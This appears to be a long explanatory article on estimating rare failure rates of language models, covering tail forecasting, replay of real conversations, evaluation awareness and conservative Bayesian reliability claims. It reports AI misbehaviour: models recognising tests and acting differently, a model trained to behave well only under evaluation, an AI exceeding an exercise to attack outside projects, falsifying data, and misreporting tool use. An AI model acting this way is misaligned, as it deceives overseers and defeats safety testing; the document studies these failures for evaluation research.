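The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. The forecasts are also not 95% confidence bounds, since they were too low far more than 5% of the time.

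In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than using one fixed sentence, and counted those containing a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecast gave warning in 75% of the cases where no test query had reached a 50% probability of such an answer but some later query did. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 standing instructions. Their worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the bell-curve forecasts.

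These were all models from 2024, and 90,000 queries is about 13 minutes of the chat assistant's traffic.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The method needs an elicitation probability for every test query. Estimating it by repeated sampling takes about a million answers to find a one-in-a-million failure. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence is quick, but misses every other wording of the same harmful advice.

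Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting its model from another company would not have.

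They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly affect the probability of a harmful answer. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised that probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A test set with only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 such rephrasings to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. This is easier than forecasting a deployment, because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one and the random split would have put versions of nearly all 309 original requests in both.

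Earlier work dealt with models that always give their most probable answer, so only the input is random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often tiny models of one to four layers output a given token, for tokens that appear between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimate could use 65,536 runs of the model, and they checked it against about 4 billion runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling.

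However, importance sampling over inputs has to find some input that triggers the output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that it often finds none for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. The leading extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probability instead. Parulekar and Liu developed a third method that was often more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally, but the extrapolation method could score better when underestimates counted as much worse, as they usually do for a safety claim.

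Two further approaches produce numbers that are easy to mistake for failure rates. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for runaway, overlong answers, using only the models' replies. They estimate the probability in stages. For example, if a tenth of prompts pass one severity level, a tenth of those pass the next, and a tenth of those pass the last, the probability is one in 1,000. But they build the prompts from tokens by a random procedure, and warn that the results do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers to one fixed prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The true probability of a harmful answer cannot be lower than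 that sum but may be higher, so the sum can refute a safety claim but cannot support one.

### When the tail does not follow the line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasts on 85,601 real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. For eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, they fitted the line to the top scores among only 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

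The small test sets and the one-word score make this a hard test, and other results differed. On a related set of prompts, with a similar score, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average and forecasts from 25,000 were too high. Forecasts of reply length and of a toxicity rating also tended to be too high, apparently because those scores flatten out near a ceiling. A developer therefore cannot assume that forecasts will err on the safe side.

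The three causes to which Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error include noise and curvature. Noise in the top few scores raises a forecast fitted to ten points on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature adds error because the true tail bends away from the line beyond the tested range. More data can reduce the noise, and a more flexible curve may reduce the error from curvature.

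The third cause is a rare kind of query that the test set happens to lack. If it makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of all queries, the probability that it is absent from $m$ test queries but present among $N$ later ones is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

If users ask about infant doses in one of every 100,000 conversations, the assistant that gets half of these questions dangerously wrong would do harm about 50 times a day. Yet the sample of 30,000 conversations would contain no such question 74% of the time. No line or other curve fitted to conversations about recipes and homework would carry information about infant doses. If the sample did include one infant-dose question, its 50% probability of a dangerous answer would tilt the whole line and could make the forecast too high.

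Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its tail follows the line. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the model for the gap between forecast and outcome. In a game where the model had to protect a password from mostly mild attacks and a few strong ones, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and also made the worst leak far less likely. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts produced models whose replies were mostly asterisks. A gentler version preserved normal replies and cut the error about threefold. Training against a score can also make it a less reliable measure, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in text the score does not cover. They checked longer replies for such leaks and found none.

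Everything so far assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Similar distributions are not enough, because two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail, as Schwarzer and Niekum prove.

Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt. In the worked example, the worst query has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer. An attacker who found that query and sent it 100 times would have a more than 80% chance of getting at least one.

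## Whether tests resemble real use

The infant-dose example was invented, but real models' failure rates also vary greatly with the operational profile. Zhao cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions all resembled the first test would get a wrong answer about one time in 11. Someone whose questions all resembled the second would get one almost half the time, and an even mix would give a failure rate of 27%. (The mixes are hypothetical, since nobody measured what real users ask.)

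A profile that lists only topics may still be too coarse. Zhao also cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points with the formatting of the prompt, although the meaning stayed the same. Zhao therefore splits the profile in two. $P(d)$ is how often users bring a certain demand $d$, such as a question about an infant's dose, and $K(x\mid d)$ is how often they put that demand in the exact form $x$. The failure rate becomes

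$$p=\sum_d P(d)\sum_x K(x\mid d)\,F(x).$$

A test that uses one standard wording per demand replaces the inner sum with a single term, so it can give the wrong rate even if every $P(d)$ is right.

Many safety tests do not try to match any profile. Zhao compares testing that looks for faults to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to whatever the learner does badly. Testing that estimates how a system will do in use is more like the driving exam. The share of manoeuvres a learner botches in lessons does not predict how well they will drive to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, reports results on difficult prompts built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

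An analyst can sometimes correct an unrepresentative test by reweighting it, as in importance sampling, and conformal prediction has a similar correction. Reweighting works only if the analyst knows how often each kind of request occurs in the test and in real use, and it can't account for kinds of request that the test left out. When a company doesn't know a frequency precisely, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. If between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 requests are infant-dose questions, the assistant that gets half of them dangerously wrong does so between 50 and 5,000 times a day. Testing it on more infant-dose questions would not narrow that range.

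### Benchmark questions and others like them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to test many models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things a benchmark score might estimate. They are benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of which these are a sample.

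The average score estimates both, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose the benchmark has $n$ questions and the model tries each one $m$ times. Let $W$ be the average variance between tries at the same question, and $B$ the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{W}{nm}\ \text{for these questions,}\qquad \frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}\ \text{for the wider population.}$$

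Repeating each question shrinks only the terms with $W$. (The ratio $B/(B+W)$ is the correlation $\rho$ that made repeated answers to the same prompt weak evidence.) If a model always gets 160 of 200 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. Only new questions would narrow that interval.

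Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Evaluators commonly base confidence intervals on the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt n$. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, but too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

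The study also fitted a model that treats each question's difficulty as a random quantity. This model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions, and it showed patterns that the averages had hidden. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between tries at the same question but more between questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the models found the questions. Questions that seem alike to a person may therefore not be alike in how well a model answers them.

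Generalized accuracy is still not enough to support a safety claim, because it covers the wider population of questions like the benchmark's rather than the questions a chat assistant receives in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can take its test inputs from them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The model being considered for release then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. The researchers used the share of replies with a given failure to forecast how often that failure would occur in the new model's first weeks of use. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the results with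 the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were kinds of misconduct, such as inventing search results. The conversations, and therefore the forecasts, cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files.

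Simulation was good at predicting whether a failure rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods applied to 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the existing test prompts, so the test gave no direction and the researchers scored it as wrong.

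Forecasts of the rates themselves were mixed. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show the range, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Previous model's real rate | Simulated rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
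| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only three. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, including eight of the eleven for disallowed content. Underestimates are the worse kind of error for a safety claim because they make the model look safer than it is. To allow for an error as large as the worst one here, a company would have to multiply every forecast by 21.

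Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance, the first being that simulation would do better than assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next. The data did not support it. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures, so the first and the last two rows of the table largely determined the average.

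The second hypothesis was that simulation would beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047. After seeing the results, however, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the data for the comparison methods. Both corrections counted against simulation, and the one that affected this comparison raised the p-value from 0.006. The researchers no longer treat the result as confirmation. After GPT-5.4's release, they had also improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

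The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misconduct would appear in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. An audit of roughly 700,000 conversations found no new kind. Misconduct occurring at that rate would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared ten times or more, but the evidence for this is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit detected calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and was the only new one they knew of.

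To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Any difference between those replies and the ones it had given users must come from the simulation's tools and settings, such as a search tool that works differently. They then had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations, and the difference between the two sets of simulated replies measures the effect of changes in what users ask. The simulation's tools and settings caused most of the large errors. If they had matched the real ones perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operational profile therefore has to cover a model's tools and settings as well as its users' messages, and in this study the tools and settings were harder to reproduce.

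That is encouraging for developers, who can fix their testing setup more easily than they can predict their users. But all four models were successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues caution that the results do not show how well the method would work if a new model could do something new and people began to use it differently. Failure rates also varied while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was adjusting instructions and safeguards during those weeks.

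OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if each conversation with the chat assistant had only one message, a failure just below that rate could happen 50 times a day.

Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

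Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files that may no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had a copy of the original code, the record of the original run and examples of past tool responses.

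### Models that can tell a test from real use

Williams and colleagues also used real conversations because a model can recognise conventional tests. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. The cues in the conventional tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

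Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, threatens exchangeability in a way that doesn't arise with valves. An inspector can spoil a valve test by picking an unrepresentative batch, but being tested doesn't make a valve stick less. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including any sign that the conversation is a test. Even if a test matches real use in every respect its designers thought to check, the model's response to some remaining cue can make its failure rate in the test differ from its failure rate in real use.

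Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and had 12 models judge them. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

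Some of that success came from an irrelevant cue, which model had written the replies. This explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' scores for real-use transcripts, and in one experiment all six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Replayed conversations can therefore carry traces of the older model in their earlier turns.

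Testers can make it much harder for models to tell simulated sessions from real ones when the tasks are ordinary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes everyday programming tasks run in a simulated coding environment built at the UK AI Security Institute. Shown one simulated and one real session, the best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. But all of them could still recognise scenarios as tests when these offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

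Souly and colleagues attribute this to the task rather than the environment. A model that can sabotage its own replacement has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files look, because such situations rarely occur in its normal use. They point out that this need not invalidate the result, since the same task would arouse the same suspicion if it came up in real use.

### How far apart two failure rates can be

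A model can respond only to its input, so if test inputs had exactly the same distribution as real ones, it would fail at the same rate in testing as in real use, however good it was at spotting tests. The difference between the two distributions therefore limits how much the failure rates can differ.

Write $P$ for the distribution of test inputs and $Q$ for that of real inputs. With $F(x)$ as the probability of failure on input $x$, the real failure rate minus the test failure rate is

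$$\sum_x \bigl[Q(x)-P(x)\bigr]F(x).$$

Since $F(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model always fails on inputs that are more common in real use than in tests, and never fails on any others. It then equals the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Hence

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{test}}+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

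A detector shows how large that distance must at least be. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that it labels as tests. It is right about a share $P(A)$ of the test inputs and $1-Q(A)$ of the real ones, and the average of these two shares is its balanced accuracy $b$. Because $A$ is one particular event,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge P(A)-Q(A)=2b-1.$$

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.5. If tests have established a failure rate below one in 10,000, the lowest upper limit this reasoning can give for the failure rate in real use is 50.01%, or about five million harmful conversations a day. Even a test failure rate of zero would lower that limit only to 50%.

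The measured detectors are in this region or beyond it. GPT-5.2's labels in the OpenAI study imply a distance of at least 0.93 between conventional tests and real traffic. For the scores that Li and colleagues report, a similar argument gives a distance of at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-a)}$, where $a$ is the score. That is 0.31 for the weakest judges and 0.53 for the best. (These distances are between whole transcripts, so they include differences in who wrote the replies as well as differences in the inputs.)

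For the limit to stay close to one in 10,000, the distance between simulated and real conversations would have to be about one in 10,000. Even the best possible detector would then have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50005. Nobody could confirm this by experiment, because measuring a single detector that precisely would take up to 190 million transcripts of each kind, and a better detector might still exist. GPT-5.2 gave simulated and real conversations near-identical labels, which is reassuring about the cues it used but puts no upper limit on the distance.

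Even a tiny difference between tests and real use can matter. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a trigger that appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones. If the model fails with probability $\ell_1$ when the trigger is present and $\ell_0$ when it is absent, the two failure rates differ by $(\delta-\varepsilon)(\ell_1-\ell_0)$. Suppose the trigger never appears in tests, appears in one real conversation in 1,000, and causes harm half the time. The real failure rate is then at least one in 2,000, or 5,000 harmful conversations a day out of 10 million, yet the tests may show no failures. The best possible detector for telling test inputs from real ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5005, so an evaluator would probably conclude that the tests were indistinguishable from real use.

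### Whether behaviour changes

A large distance between test and real prompts shows only that the two failure rates could differ. If the only difference were that every test prompt began with "Question 1" and no real prompt did, the distance would be 1, but a model unaffected by the phrase would fail equally often on both. The evidence is mixed on whether models act on the differences they detect.

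A model can be trained to behave differently in tests than in real use, which is the worst case for safety testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during tests but not in real use. A model that likewise withheld harmful answers only during tests could pass a test of any length. The example doesn't show whether such a habit would arise without deliberate training.

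Models without such training often behave more cautiously when they mention being tested. *SayDo* (2026) had language models control robots in simulated hazardous tasks and searched their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced this suspicion and 39% of those where it did not, but the study found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right response might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid after deciding that the evaluator probably wanted it to.

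How often a model refuses harmful requests can also depend on the kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests that often led it to mention tests. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when its reasoning mentioned a possible test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning mentioned a possible test of its safety. Part of the gap is due to the requests themselves, since the most blatant ones may prompt both suspicion and refusal. Giving every request equal weight shrinks the gap between no suspicion and a suspected safety test from 45 points to 35.

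To check for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The model refused 21.9 percentage points more often when the sentence described a test of its ability to refuse than when it described a test of its ability to follow complex instructions. The experiment did not compare a test with real use. Overall, the model went along with 55% of the harmful requests. If suspicion fully explained the difference in refusals and never arose in real use, the true figure would have been 65%. That correction would be modest for a common failure, but it could be far larger for a rare one, because all the failures might occur in the few conversations where the model did not suspect a test.

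Other results suggest weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

That paper also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

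Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the models had been behaving well only because they thought they were being tested, describing the situation as real should have raised compliance.

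The same study tested whether 37 open models could tell tests from real use, and 24 did better than chance. Several of the better models were mainly recognising the format. Gemma2-9B scored 0.68 on ordinary transcripts, but 0.51, about chance, on a set where test-style formatting was equally common in tests and real use. Nayan and colleagues also compared measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant.

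A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of suspicion, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which responses contained one. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) accordingly treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it as three separate measurements.

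A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a simulated hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model apparent internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. The institute could not yet tell whether it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. If so, the 60 runs are weak evidence about what it would do to real targets.

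Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's previous model. Taken alone, Astra's result gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 400 on its falsification rate for that task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

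OpenAI tested Astra by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and the previous model took 73. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for the previous model and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still took about 57% fewer such actions than the previous model. This result is better evidence for the difference between the two models than for either model's rate, because the exclusion would miss any tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't say so in its written reasoning.

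This problem largely doesn't affect the chat assistant's 30,000 graded conversations. The company selected them from real use after they had taken place, so no cue could have distinguished them from the rest of the assistant's conversations. But a company can collect this kind of evidence only after release, when users have already encountered any failures in the sample.

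## Combining test results with prior belief

After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the company wants to state the probability that its assistant's failure rate is below one in 10,000. Bayesian analysis can give that probability, unlike a confidence bound, but the company first has to specify what it believed about the rate before the test.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible failure rate by the probability of the test result at that rate. For $n$ clean conversations and a prior density $f(p)$, the posterior is

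$$f(p\mid n\text{ clean})\propto(1-p)^n f(p),$$

rescaled so that the total is 1. High rates lose nearly all their weight, because they would have made a clean sample very unlikely. Low rates keep theirs.

A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior and 30,000 clean conversations, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about one in 10,000. That limit is almost the same as the confidence bound, so anyone who reads the bound as a probability is in effect assuming a uniform prior. This prior is odd for a commercial product because it gives even odds, before the test, that the assistant does harm in more than half of its conversations. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it gives more weight to very low and very high rates. Its 95% limit is 6.4 in 100,000, or 640 harmful conversations a day, compared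 with 1,000 under the uniform prior.

The Jeffreys limit stays at 64% of the uniform one however many tests pass without a failure, because both limits shrink in inverse proportion to $n$. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify. These assumptions do little harm when the data outweigh them, but they can determine the result when there are few or no failures.

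### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini did the calculation for a system that runs continuously. They described the prior by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which work roughly like $a$ failures in $b$ hours of imaginary earlier testing. A real test with $x$ failures in $t_0$ hours changes the expected failure rate from $a/b$ to $(a+x)/(b+t_0)$. If the test had no failures, the probability of running for another $t$ hours without one is

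$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

Littlewood and Strigini expressed ignorance by treating all rates as equally likely ($a=1$, $b=0$), which reduces the expression to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. This is one half when $t$ equals $t_0$, so an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another $t_0$. The more obvious choice, making $a$ and $b$ almost zero so that only the real data count, does not work in the case of interest, where there are no failures, because the limiting posterior has an infinite total and yields no probabilities.

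After 30,000 clean conversations, the odds are even that the chat assistant's next 30,000 will also be clean. The chance that a full day of 10 million conversations will be clean is 0.3%. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion.

Anyone who claims much more reliability than a short test can support must have believed most of the claim beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini asked what prior would lead an observer to give even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand. With one such prior, the observer already puts the chance of lasting a million hours at 45.8% before the test, which raises it to 50%.

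A strong prior might come from the developer's track record. If a development method has met its target in all $n$ earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next project to meet its target with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But this treats the new product as a draw from the same population, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of how alike two software projects are. Using evidence from an earlier version of the same system requires a similar belief, that the new version is no worse. The developer would also have to know that the eight earlier products really met their targets, which for very low failure rates is just as hard to establish as it is for the new product.

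### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable result.

One motivation for the method was the argument over the shutdown software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software met it, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when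 that inference is justified.

Suppose an expert believes with probability $1-x$ that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most $y$. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the failure probability is exactly $y$ if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then $x+y-xy$. To bring this down to one in 1,000, the expert could be 99.91% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, but that is more confidence than most experts would claim.

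Tests without a failure quickly improve the failure probability an expert can claim, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. An expert who is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most one in 2,000 can claim only about one in 95 before testing, but about one in 1,750 after 50 failure-free demands. The claim never gets better than one in 2,000, however long the testing continues.

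The chat company meets the same obstacle. Suppose it is 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, but specifies nothing else about its prior belief. In the worst case, it puts all of that 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above it. The chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 conversations is 5% at either rate, so a clean sample isn't evidence for one rate over the other. The company would still be 90% sure after 30,000 clean conversations, or even after 30 million.

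Bishop and colleagues expected real experts to find this too pessimistic, since most people would take a very long clean record as evidence of a very low rate. The remedy is to state a second belief. Suppose the company is also 50% sure that the rate is practically zero, meaning at most one in a million. The worst prior now has three parts:

| Failure rate | Prior | Chance of 30,000 clean conversations | Posterior |
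|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% | 97% | 95.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Just above 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 1.0% |

The company's confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 rises from 90% to 99%. Nearly all of the increase depends on the second belief, that the rate is practically zero. If the company were only 10% sure of that, its confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 would rise to 96.5%. If it were 1% sure, its confidence would rise to 91.6%.

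The test adds much less support to the second belief, that the rate is at most one in a million. The worst prior for this claim is different, because it puts the 40% just above one in a million. With that prior, the company's confidence in the claim rises only from 50% to 55%. The company can therefore be 99% sure that harmful conversations average no more than 1,000 a day, but only 55% sure that they average no more than ten.

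An assessor therefore has to find the worst prior again for each new question. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing one from a different question makes the answer too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for the probability that a given number of future demands will all succeed. In one example, an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed needs 4,602 failure-free demands under a complete uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The other details of the uniform prior,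 which few people would defend, had reduced the requirement by about 42,000 demands.

### Grounds for believing in a very low rate

Bishop and colleagues distinguish two reasons for expecting very few failures. An expert might argue that a device is so simple, and its verification so thorough, that it may have no faults at all. Or the expert might accept that a system is too complicated to be free of faults, but believe that it fails extremely rarely. They think experts would be more comfortable defending the first view, because people are poor at judging probabilities at the extreme ends of a distribution. (The same difficulty arises when risk analysts ask experts for the probability of a whole chain of events leading to an accident.)

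The first argument hardly applies to a language model that samples its outputs, because almost any sequence of tokens has some probability, so a rate of exactly zero is not credible for most harms. The worked example requires only a rate below one in a million, but that is a belief of the second kind. A forecast from near misses could give it some support, although such forecasts have sometimes been badly wrong.

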